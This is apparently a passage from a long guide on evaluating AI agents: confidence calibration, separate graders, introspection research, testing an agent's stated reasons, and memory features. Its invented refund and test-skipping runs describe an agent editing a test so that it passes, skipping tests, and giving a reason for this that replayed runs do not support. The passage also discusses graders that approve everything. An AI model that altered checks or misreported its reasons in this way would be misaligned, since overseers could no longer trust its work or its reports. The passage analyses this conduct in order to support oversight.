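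Other differences between the studies explain less of the gap. Reviewers gave a correctness rating in one study and a probability in the other, but AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. Gemini rated so many patches near 100 percent that ties pushed its AUROC towards 0.5, but this doesn't explain the other two models' results. Reviewers in the second study had more access to the code, which should have helped them. Chance can't explain the gap either, since the upper ends of the intervals reported for GPT and Claude are 0.70 and 0.67. Finding the cause would require giving the same reviewers both sets of patches, which neither study did.

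The invented agent works over many steps and tests its changes before it closes a ticket, so its patches resemble those in the second study. The company shouldn't count on anything close to 0.99 until it has measured its reviewer's error rates on its own tickets.

### What past results can correct

A company that knows how often its agent really succeeds can correct the agent's confidence. A common method, Platt scaling, converts each stated estimate *s* into a corrected probability:

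*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × *s* + *b*))

The company chooses *a* and *b* so that the corrected figures match the outcomes of past runs. When Kaddour and colleagues applied this correction to GPT's reviews, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. This measure groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate in each group.

But as long as *a* is positive, the formula keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58. The corrected estimates are accurate on average but give little help in identifying which patch failed. Suppose 90 of the invented agent's 400 runs fail, and engineers check the 100 runs with the lowest ratings, which are the same runs before and after recalibration. If the ratings discriminate no better than chance, those 100 runs will contain about 22 failures, the same as 100 runs picked at random. *Uncertainty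 Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate with all three of its prompting methods. It recommends using such scores to rank runs until someone has recalibrated them, which works only if the scores rank the runs well.

An agent could also learn from its own successes and failures. To test whether models do, Barkan and colleagues offered them a series of nine contracts, each for one short programming task. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for success and losing $1 for failure. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Everything that happened on earlier contracts stayed in the conversation. They ran 512 series per model.

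By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts as before and earned roughly nothing. But Sonnet 3.5's AUROC didn't improve, and most other models' improved only a little. Every model still predicted success more than half the time, even though half of its recent attempts had failed.

A model can raise its profits by accepting fewer contracts, even if it gets no better at telling which ones it can fulfil. Suppose it accepts 60 percent of the contracts it can fulfil and 40 percent of those it can't. Since half the contracts are of each kind, it earns an average of 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.40 = $0.10 per contract, compared with nothing if it accepts them all. An agent can therefore learn from experience to be more cautious without learning to predict which tasks it will fail. The experiment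 is limited because the researchers switched off the reasoning models' hidden reasoning, so that these models couldn't solve a task before estimating their chances.

A company can better distinguish successful runs from failed ones if it uses past results to train a separate program. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained simple classifiers to predict success from the activations of three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One classifier averages the activations recorded at the end of each action, and another uses measures of how much the activations change from step to step. The better of the two reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84 on shell, database and Python tasks. Classifiers based on the probabilities of the model's output words reached between 0.45 and 0.70, or between 0.58 and 0.80 when they used changes in those probabilities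 over the run.

Mammen and colleagues call their method passive introspection, although it uses a program to measure the model from outside rather than relying on the model's own reports. They tested each classifier on the same kind of task it had been trained on, with runs of at most ten turns, and didn't compare the classifiers with asking the model directly.

### New conversations and searches for faults

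Khullar and colleagues provide the best evidence for reviewing in a new conversation, because they compared ratings of the same patches. Song's newer test in *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found smaller benefits. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. The same model then looked for the errors under four conditions. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the reviewer found.

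| Review | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| New conversation, finished work only | 28.6 |
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1 |
| New conversation, finished work and original request | 23.8 |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.7 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows is statistically reliable. So the experiment suggests that a second look works better in a new conversation, but not that a new conversation beats a single review in the old one. Even this comparison is flawed, because the model reviewed in Korean in the old conversation and in English in the new one. The best reviewer missed 73 percent of the errors.

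The first version of Song's paper reported three advantages. Song later checked the records and found that 92 percent of the error descriptions in one set of results appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so there was no way to confirm that the reviewing model had produced them. After Song excluded that set, two of the three advantages were no longer significant. A harness that saved each reviewer's raw output would have shown whether the model wrote the descriptions.

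Reviewers who also had the original request did slightly worse than those without it, but the difference may be due to chance and is a poor reason to hide the request. A reviewer of the refund ticket needs the request and the refund policy, but not the agent's own remarks about how well the work went.

A new conversation doesn't change what the reviewer looks for, so Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the reviewer to search for bugs before estimating a patch's chance of success. The average estimate fell to 61 percent for GPT, 62 percent for Gemini and 47 percent for Claude, all still well above the true success rates. One failed patch added a field to the list of data that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 percent chance of success. The reviewer that searched for bugs noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the results,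 and gave it 25 percent.

For GPT, the bug-searching prompt mostly lowered every estimate. Ratings of passing and failing patches fell by almost the same amount, AUROC went from 0.58 to 0.55, and Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews gave far better calibration. For Gemini and Claude, ratings fell more for failing patches than for passing ones. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude, though neither difference was statistically significant. A bug-searching review cost $0.52 on average, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one. At 400 tickets a month, that is $208 instead of $92, and the extra $116 is worth paying only if the review catches more faults rather than just making the agent sound less sure.

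### Other models and executable tests

Having a different model review the work avoids self-attribution bias, which Khullar and colleagues found mainly when the judge had written the patch. It might also avoid self-preference, the tendency to favour one's own output over others'. Earlier research cited in their paper attributes self-preference partly to familiarity, since models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them.

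Kaddour and colleagues tested whether self-preference explained the overconfidence, using 25 patches per comparison. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74 percent chance of working and Gemini's 51 percent, which the researchers describe as self-preference. But Gemini also favoured GPT's patches, giving them 91 percent and its own 72 percent. GPT's patches did work more often in the main experiment, so the simplest reading is that both models found them better or more convincing. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

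Changing the judge did not clearly improve discrimination either. GPT's AUROC on Gemini's patches was 0.39, below chance, and Gemini's on GPT's was 0.55, though 25 patches are too few for a firm conclusion. A vote among several models can also create false confidence. When three models predicted the outcome before the work began, they agreed on 87 percent of tasks but were correct on only 13 percent of those. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44 percent of tasks and were correct on 38 percent of those.

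Executable tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Both large coding studies used the project's tests to determine whether a patch had worked, and treated the models' ratings only as predictions of that result. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study couldn't run anything, so the study shows how poor a judgment from reading alone can be, but not how much better the reviewers would have done with tests.

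A test is only useful if the agent can't change it to suit the work. In the refund ticket, all 212 tests passed because the agent had edited one. The harness should run the original tests from a copy the agent can't modify, and a person should approve any change to the expected results. Even then, the tests may not cover everything the code does, so the company would still need some human review.

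Outside evidence helps in a similar way when the work under review is written text. Song had models review the draft of the *Cross-Context Review* paper in new conversations. The first review found 15 errors but missed wrong or invented author names in seven of the paper's 15 references. A later review that focused on the references found those errors. The published first version still credited Tsui with percentages that don't appear in Tsui's paper, and Song found this error only by checking every citation against its source.

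### A separate grader

Some products combine these remedies. Anthropic's "outcomes" feature adds a grader to an agent's run. The company using the feature writes a rubric, a list of criteria for acceptable work, and the grader checks the result against each one. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the grader has its own context window so that the agent's choices don't influence it. If the result fails any criterion, the agent receives an explanation and tries again. The limit is three rounds by default and can be raised to 20. The log shows the grader's explanation but not its reasoning.

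A new context alone doesn't make the grader strict, because it uses the same model and tools as the agent. In *Outcomes*, a guide published by Anthropic, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) warn that "the default failure mode is a grader that approves everything," and they advise developers to demand evidence for each criterion. In their example, an agent writes a brief about the economics of charging electric cars, and the rubric requires a charging company's net loss from its official annual or quarterly report. The grader rejected a first draft that cited a news article and a second that cited a press release on the regulator's website, then passed the third. If the rubric had required only figures from a named company, either of the earlier drafts could have passed that item.

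Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents with the outcomes feature completed more tasks than agents in an ordinary prompting loop. The advantage was at most 10 points and was greatest on the most difficult tasks. Anthropic was testing its own product. The announcement does not separate the effects of the new context, the rubric and the extra attempts, and a detailed rubric would probably have helped the agent even without a grader.

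An engineering post by Anthropic reports that such a grader can need repeated tuning. In the author's system, one agent wrote whole applications and another tested them by clicking through them as a user would. Early versions of the testing agent found real problems, then reasoned their way to approving the work anyway. It took several rounds of reading the agent's logs, finding judgments the author disagreed with and rewriting the prompt before the grading was reasonable, and some bugs still got through. But the author found it much easier to make a separate judge sceptical than to make the working agent critical of itself. In one comparison, the full system cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent but produced a playable game, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. After a stronger model arrived, the author found the grader an unnecessary expense on tasks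 the model already handled reliably.

For the refund ticket, a criterion such as "refunds are correct" would let the grader approve the work after seeing that all tests pass. A better criterion would require the sample refund to be exactly 10.05 and require the grader to run the version of the refund test that existed before the agent started work.

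## What an agent can report about its own reasons

A grader can reject the refund ticket without knowing why the agent edited the test. The company would still like to know, because a fix aimed at the wrong cause leaves the behaviour in place, and the obvious way to find out is to ask the agent. In another invented run, the agent skips every test that involves dates, including the time-zone test, and closes the ticket. When an engineer asks, "Why did you skip the tests?", the agent answers, "Because they were slow."

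### Where the answer could come from

When an agent says it skipped the tests because they were slow, that answer could come from three sources. The first is the visible record. If an earlier test run printed "finished in 14 minutes", anyone who reads the log can see that the tests were slow. The second is general knowledge. Language models learn from text in which programmers often complain about slow tests, so "slow" is a good guess about any skipped test, whether or not speed mattered this time. The third is the model's internal states at the step where it decided to skip the tests. Only the third would be introspection, and the wording of the answer doesn't show which source it came from.

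*Can LLMs Introspect?* cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper for the finding that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour, and urges caution about models' explanations of themselves too.

An agent that explains its reasons from the log or from general knowledge may well be correct, but it has no more authority than anyone else who has read the log.

### A test for privileged access

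To test for privileged access, researchers give two models the same evidence and ask both to predict or explain the first model's behaviour. The first model should do better if it knows something about itself that the second can't learn from that evidence.

Suppose the invented company takes 400 old tickets, changes one detail in each, and asks the agent whether it would skip a test. The company then runs the agent on the altered tickets to check its predictions. The agent is correct on 284 of them, or 71 percent. A model from another company, which has read the same past runs, predicts the agent's behavior correctly on 280, or 70 percent.

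The agent's score of 71 percent is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the outsider did almost as well. If the two sets of predictions are treated as independent samples, the one-point difference has a margin of error of about six points either way. The company would need roughly 33,000 predictions from each model to reliably detect a real one-point difference. The score may not reflect much knowledge of any kind. If the agent skips no tests on 70 percent of the tickets, an observer who always predicts no skipped tests will also score 70 percent.

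A larger gap, such as 85 to 70 percent, would be more interesting but would still need checking. The agent might just be better at predicting any model, so each model should also predict the other. The agent might also work through the altered ticket and report what it would do. That would be a real advantage of having the same weights, but the company could only use it to predict what the agent is likely to do, not to learn what caused the earlier skip.

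### Models that predict themselves

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical scenarios, and trained other models to predict the same behaviour. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did. Researchers disagree about what this means. Lindsey thinks a model has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but that the experiment doesn't show that the model is aware of its own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that the models may have simulated their own response to each scenario, as in the ticket example.

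Song and colleagues (not the Song who wrote *Cross-Context Review*) proposed another explanation in 2025. According to Lindsey, they found that models are better at predicting models that resemble them in behaviour or design. A model resembles itself most closely, so it should predict itself best even without introspection. They found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would produce.

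Knowledge of language is a convenient subject for such tests because a model can answer the question "Is this sentence grammatical?" and also assigns probabilities to the words of the sentence. If its answers drew on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match a very similar model's. Liu and colleagues list Song's work on knowledge of language among the negative results on introspection. Song and colleagues also require a self-report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. The invented agent's explanation would fail this standard if another model could read the agent's log and explain it equally well with no more computation.

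Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether models can predict their own surprising behaviour. They collected thousands of cases in which they knew whether an edit to the prompt would change what a model did. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each once on 23,944 cases about itself and once on the same number about the other. On well over a thousand new cases per model, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which read only the transcript and had no training on the cases, did about as well as the trained models.

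Li and colleagues, however, did find privileged access in the same two small models when testing whether a hint planted in the prompt had changed an answer. Binder and colleagues had found none in that setting with larger models. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li's. Such effects may be fragile, or a model may need more training before it can use any private information about such varied behaviour.

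*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (their tendencies to respond in certain ways), but that this ability doesn't transfer easily between models or tasks. *Masked by Consensus* (2026), however, describes earlier work on whether models know when they are right, in which predictors trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as those built from one model's internal signals. An agent's privileged access, if it has any, seems small and dependent on the question.

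### Explanations that help an observer

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't come from introspection. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide the best recent evidence for this. They gave 18 models yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and asked for explanations. Another model acted as an observer and predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, with at most two details changed. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

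gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 80 percent of the time with them, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 33 percent. Explanations from each of the 18 models helped, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 percent.

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. Reasoning models may have had an advantage because they could draw on their own reasoning text. But Gemma 3, which does not reason before answering, also did slightly better with its own explanations. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged self-knowledge.

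The advantage is small. For an observer who is wrong 30 percent of the time without explanations, a three-point gain raises accuracy by 0.9 points. The outsider was also weak, because the replacement explanation came from a model that was explaining its own decision and hadn't studied the first model's behaviour. An outsider who had seen hundreds of the first model's decisions might have explained them just as well. The experiment therefore shows that models weigh things somewhat differently and that their explanations partly reflect this.

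Some explanations made observers' predictions worse. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model steered into the men. The principle was a plausible reason for the first choice, but it would have ruled out the second. The model answered each version of the question only once, so some reversals of this kind could be due to chance. In a check on two open models, chance did not explain most of the failures.

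Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit for any of five observer models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, when they asked Qwen models to explain surprising behaviour. After training on the results of past investigations, the Qwen models wrote explanations that helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones with confident, specific and often wrong claims. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because the tasks were different. In the other study, a model weighed a short list of features, while in theirs it did something odd in an open-ended conversation. A reviewer of the invented agent mostly wants explanations of that kind of odd behaviour.

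### Injected concepts and learned habits

Lindsey's experiments test for introspection more directly because he changed the model's internal states himself. While a model processed its prompt, he added a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as bread. He told the model in the prompt that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. Claude models sometimes reported the injection correctly, and they seldom reported one in trials where he injected nothing.

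*Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that an injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model could pass the test by noticing that something was odd, without sensing that someone had changed its activations. The paper repeats the experiment on open models and adds trials that leave the activations unchanged but tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the original pattern when they could report only whether an injection had occurred. But they also often reported an injection when the only unusual thing was the prompt. With a third option, manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result in the simpler test and also failed the harder one.

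This shows that a model can pass the original test without being able to tell where a disturbance came from. It doesn't show that Claude lacks introspection, since the researchers couldn't inject anything into Claude. *Can LLMs Introspect?* also describes Lederman and Mahowald's argument that models can detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. An agent with this ability might be able to report that something was unusual at step 18, but it would still be far from explaining why it changed the rounding.

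In other experiments, models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' activations. In one, the label showed how strongly a fact the model had learned competed with a false claim in the prompt, such as "the capital of France is Rome". Gemma 3 27B chose the right label out of three 48 percent of the time, which the researchers took as a sign of introspection. But a simple classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57 percent of the time. The model could have used the same surface clues, so its score is not evidence that it had access to its activations.

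Models are better at describing habits they acquired in training. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights, which set how much each feature of an option counted relative to the others. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately, even when the researchers controlled for the possibility that they were inferring them from the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that a model may have learned these facts about itself in training, rather than by monitoring its decisions. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-5 was about as good as people at explaining how it weighed different factors, while GPT-4o was not.

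An agent might correctly report that it tends to skip slow tests but be wrong that slowness was why it skipped them on a particular ticket. The company should ask about the general tendency and the specific reason separately.

### Reasons that leave out the hint

Since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues used the method, researchers have planted hints in prompts to test models' explanations of their answers. A multiple-choice question might come with the remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model chooses B with the hint and something else without it, the hint changed the answer. The researchers then check whether the hint appears in the model's reasoning or explanation.

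Karvonen and colleagues used two kinds of hint. In one test, a user described a personal conflict and gave an opinion about who was at fault. In the other, an exam question came with a clue to one of the answers. The models answered without any hidden reasoning and then explained their answers. They should cite the hint as a reason only when it had affected the answer. The table shows the percentage of explanations that cited the hint, with 150 cases in each group.

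| Who explained the answer | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Exam clue mattered | Exam clue didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 84 | 82 | 59 | 58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 61 | 31 | 70 | 29 |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 100 | 100 | 91 | 36 |

Before training, the models almost never said that the user's opinion had influenced them. When Opus explained the larger model's answers, it always said that the opinion had influenced them. Opus probably relied on general knowledge, since models are well known for agreeing with users. It was right whenever the opinion had mattered, but it gave the same explanation when the opinion hadn't, so the explanation didn't show which case was which. Training on past investigations taught the smaller Qwen model to blame the user's opinion more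 often, but not when to do so. The larger Qwen model learned to distinguish the cases to some extent.

Hint tests are becoming less useful because newer models are less likely to follow the hints. Mayne and colleagues note that a test can't show that a model conceals a hint's influence if the hint no longer affects its answer. They quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

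### Written reasoning as a record of causes

Karvonen and colleagues found cases where the reasoning a model wrote before answering was no more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards. They asked Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30, about as often as if it had picked two shows at random. The show's fame therefore had little visible effect once it was no longer first.

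A model's reasoning can also leave out the cause of its behavior without giving a false one. When a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator, the model portrayed him as a peacemaker in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, the model planned the history in some detail in its reasoning but didn't mention how to portray Wilson. When the researchers replaced his name with a fictional one, the model portrayed the character as a peacemaker in only 3 of 30 responses. Its knowledge of the real Wilson had evidently overridden the request, but a reader couldn't have learned this from the reasoning.

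The researchers selected these examples, and the model is small, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. Larger models have similar failures. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which frontier models sometimes answered "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", so at least one of the two supporting arguments must have been wrong.

Training can make reasoning more faithful in one setting but have little effect in others. Hase and Potts developed a method that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints, but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

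Written reasoning is still useful evidence. Mayne and colleagues got similar results when observers read a model's reasoning text instead of its explanation. Karvonen and colleagues found that Opus predicted the effects of prompt edits better when Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing (AUROC 0.87) than when it didn't (0.81). The two sets of cases differed, but the visible reasoning plausibly helped.

A reviewer should treat such text as evidence of what the model wrote before it acted, and as a source of guesses about causes. In the first invented run, the agent wrote that the time-zone failure "looks unrelated" and then skipped the test. The remark may have contributed to the skip, because the model reads its earlier text when choosing its next step. The company can check by replaying the run without the remark. Even if the remark mattered, the text may omit other causes, such as the saved note or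 the position of an instruction in the prompt. If the log holds only a summary of the reasoning, that summary may also leave out causes that the full reasoning mentioned.

A missing reason is even weaker evidence. If the company searches the reasoning from all 400 runs for "customer's opinion" and finds nothing, customers' opinions may still have influenced the agent.

### Agents left without a task

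Agents can also produce long accounts of their own workings without being asked. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI three times each with the prompt "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's output from one cycle became its input for the next. The agents could save notes and send messages to a human operator, but couldn't act outside the system.

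In seven runs, the agents set themselves projects, such as designing an algorithm based on ant colonies. In four, they ran experiments on their own thinking or creativity, and in the other seven they wrote philosophy about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, while Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy. Some of this consistency is unsurprising, because each model had only three runs and Szeider used settings that allowed little randomness. Szeider may also have encouraged self-study by telling each agent in the prompt that it was autonomous, existed in cycles and was writing private notes to itself.

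A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would start the next cycle by sending the operator a message about complex systems, but it started by reading its notes. The agent then wrote that it had felt "a strong internal pull" to consult its core identity before acting, and called the failed prediction an exciting discovery.

The log shows that the prediction was wrong, but it doesn't support the pull. A simpler explanation is that Gemini's agents usually used their notes. They averaged 32 memory operations and about 5 messages per run, so an outsider who always guessed "memory" would have been right for about 86 percent of these actions. The agent next predicted that it would begin with some kind of internal reflection, which included any use of memory. Even if that came true, it would show no more self-knowledge than the outsider's guess.

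Szeider also asked the models to rate their own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). For some ratings, he gave a model another model's run history as if it were its own. The table gives each model's average rating after its own runs and after Claude Sonnet 4's.

| Model giving the rating | After its own runs | After Sonnet 4's runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| o3 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
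| Grok 4 | 1.0 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Grok's rating went from the bottom of the scale almost to the top when it received a different history. The models also rated identical histories differently, so the ratings depended on both the history and the model's own tendencies. The ratings can't show whether any of the models has experiences. Szeider doesn't claim that they do, and thinks patterns learned from human writing most plausibly explain the agents' behaviour.

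The study is useful as a record of what agents did. A company might learn that one model tends to invent projects when its instructions run out, while another writes about itself. But the agents' conclusions about their own minds are hypotheses until someone tests them against evidence other than the agents' own writing.

### Testing a stated reason

A stated reason implies a prediction. If an agent skipped the tests because they were slow, it should skip them less often when they are fast. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that checks such predictions. It collects 30 responses to a prompt, and another model looks for surprising behaviour in them. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

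In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The investigator tested several possible reasons for the mistake.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 87 |
| Parameters renamed `a` and `b` | 3 |
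| Parameters renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57 |
| Function shown without the rest of the program | 93 |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73 |
| Request to look for bugs | 43 |

The names `max` and `min` misled the model, and the surrounding code made little difference. The investigator also rejected the idea that the model was being polite about the bug, although asking the model to look for bugs halved the error rate. That edit may have worked by making the model more careful, but politeness is harder to rule out than the investigator's report suggests. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured rates and don't treat the written explanations as ground truth.

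Some of the causes identified would matter to a company that runs agents. One model invented a file name for a tool call because its standing instructions said to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file name was missing. In another case, Gemma had to look up the goals of a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user hadn't named the channel. Gemma used "xqc", the name of a famous streamer, because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, not because the streamer was famous. When the investigator changed that default, the behaviour disappeared.

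Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three kinds of tool that translate the model's activations into words or labelled features. None improved its predictions about which edits would matter, so the tools did not replace these experiments. In an earlier trial of the Twitch case, one tool produced descriptions of famous streamers and led Opus to the wrong answer.

An investigation in the study cost about $1 to $2, but most of the prompts needed only a single reply. Replaying an agent's run costs more, so the invented company should test only the reasons it plans to act on.

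Before repeating the agent's explanation, the company can check whether the agent could have seen the supposed cause. The agent can't sense elapsed time, so if no message about the tests' duration appeared before the skip, it may have supplied the reason afterwards. In this run, the log does contain the line "finished in 14 minutes".

The company restores the run to the point just before that line and lets the agent continue 20 times. It then does the same after changing only that line, to "finished in 9 seconds". The agent skips the tests in 15 of the 20 runs with slow tests and in 14 of the 20 with fast ones.

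effect of slow tests = 15/20 − 14/20 = 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05

The agent's stated reason for skipping the tests, that they are slow, is not supported, because it skips them about as often when they are fast. With so few repeats, the true effect on the skip rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 33, so slowness could still make a modest difference, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

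Slow tests and the saved note about the time-zone test might each be enough on its own to make the agent skip. If so, making the tests fast would change nothing as long as the note was there, so the company repeats both conditions without the note.

| | Slow tests | Fast tests |
|---|---|---|
| With the note | 15 of 20 skipped | 14 of 20 skipped |
| Without the note | 4 of 20 skipped | 3 of 20 skipped |

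Removing the note lowers the skip rate by 55 percentage points whether the tests are slow or fast. If the bottom row had instead shown 13 skips with slow tests and 3 with fast ones, slowness would have been a cause of skipping that the note had hidden.

These results show how the agent tends to behave in this situation, but they can't prove what happened inside the model in the original run. That run might have been one of the few in which the agent would have skipped the tests anyway. The review should therefore record that the agent gave slowness as its reason, that the repeats did not support this, and that the note had a large effect.

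## Turning findings into memory, rules and code

The invented company has used repeated runs to trace most of the skipped tests to one saved note. Deleting the note may fix that fault. To act on other findings, the company has to add something new, such as a warning about refunds, and decide where to put it.

### Four places for a finding

| Change | When it affects a run | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
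| Note in the memory store | When the harness shows it or the agent opens it | "A rounding change broke the refund test. See step 38 of the refund run." |
| Standing instruction | In every run | "Ask before changing the result that a test expects." |
| Skill | When the agent decides to load it | A guide to changing invoice calculations, with a script that checks sample refunds |
| Harness change | In every run, whatever the model decides | A program that blocks edits to a test that has just failed |

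The first three are text, which a model can overlook or misread. A harness change is code, so it suits rules that must always hold. But it is also less flexible, so a person will need a way to approve legitimate exceptions.

A standing instruction takes up space in the context window in every run, including the many that don't involve refunds. A skill takes up little space until the agent loads it, but the agent has to recognise when it applies. Kellogg (2026) adds in *Agent Memory Patterns* that an agent doesn't need memory if it doesn't need to learn.

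### Lessons written after a failure

Written lessons of this kind go back to Reflexion, a method that Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. When an agent learns that it has failed a task, for example from a failed test, it writes a few sentences about what went wrong. The harness includes them in the prompt for the next attempt, without changing the model's weights.

Reflexion's agents retried the same task, but an agent in daily use seldom gets the same ticket twice, so its lessons have to help with other tickets. Even on a repeated task, a lesson can seem more useful than it is. Suppose an agent has a 70 percent chance of success each time it attempts a certain ticket. It fails once, writes a useless lesson and tries again. Its chance of success is still 70 percent, so about seven in ten useless lessons will seem to have worked.

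*Beyond Meta-Reasoning* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes metacognitive consolidation, a method for carrying lessons from one problem to others. For each problem, one copy of a model proposes a solution, another looks for the first suspicious step, and a third accepts the answer, corrects it or orders a new attempt. After each batch of problems, the system selects those where it accepted the first answer and those where it ran out of attempts. It condenses its notes on both groups into a short lesson, then merges recent lessons into a body of general advice. Lessons fade out when recent batches no longer support them.

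With GPT-4o-mini, this system solved 85.1 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems. Step-by-step reasoning alone solved 72.7 percent, and a vote among several answers solved 78.9 percent with about twice as many tokens. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose from 7.7 to 88.7 percent, while the best competing method reached 41.3 percent. These gains come from both the lessons and checking each solution. The puzzle is also close to a best case, because a trick that solves one puzzle often helps with the next, while software tickets vary much more.

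The system selects its examples without knowing the correct answers. If it immediately accepts a wrong answer, that answer counts as one of its best and can shape the next lesson. Drawing on successes is still a good idea. Suppose the invented agent used a tool in 40 runs and failed in three. A memory that recorded only failures would contain three warnings about the tool and no record of the 37 runs that went well.

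### Dreaming

Anthropic launched its dreaming feature on 6 May 2026. Dreaming looks for patterns across many sessions and agents, whereas compaction works within a single conversation with one agent (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Dreaming runs as a separate job that reads a memory store and up to 100 past transcripts, then writes a new store and leaves the original unchanged. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company using the agents chooses the model and can add general instructions, such as to ignore one-off debugging notes. The job typically takes a few minutes to a few hours. The company then attaches the new store to later runs or discards it.

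The job leaves its own transcript, so an engineer can check what the model read before it wrote a particular line. If the job fails or someone cancels it, a partly written store remains, and the company should take care not to attach it by mistake. Instructions steer the job only broadly. A request to change a specific sentence usually has no effect, so an engineer who wants to remove "Skip it" has to edit the new store directly.

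Anthropic lets developers choose whether dreaming updates memory automatically or waits for their approval. Automatic updates save time, but several agents can share one store, so a wrong entry could affect all of them before a person reads it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes one safeguard, a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from. Developers can also restore earlier versions and give agents read-only access to a shared store.

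The launch announcement gives one figure for the benefits of dreaming, from a customer's own tests. At Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, completion rates rose about sixfold after agents began to remember workarounds for file types and tools. Since a rate can't exceed 100 percent, the agents must have completed no more than about 17 percent of their tasks before. A few recurring obstacles may have stopped most runs, in which case a few notes could have made a large difference. The announcement omits how many runs Harvey compared and whether anything else changed.

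### Tests of agent memory

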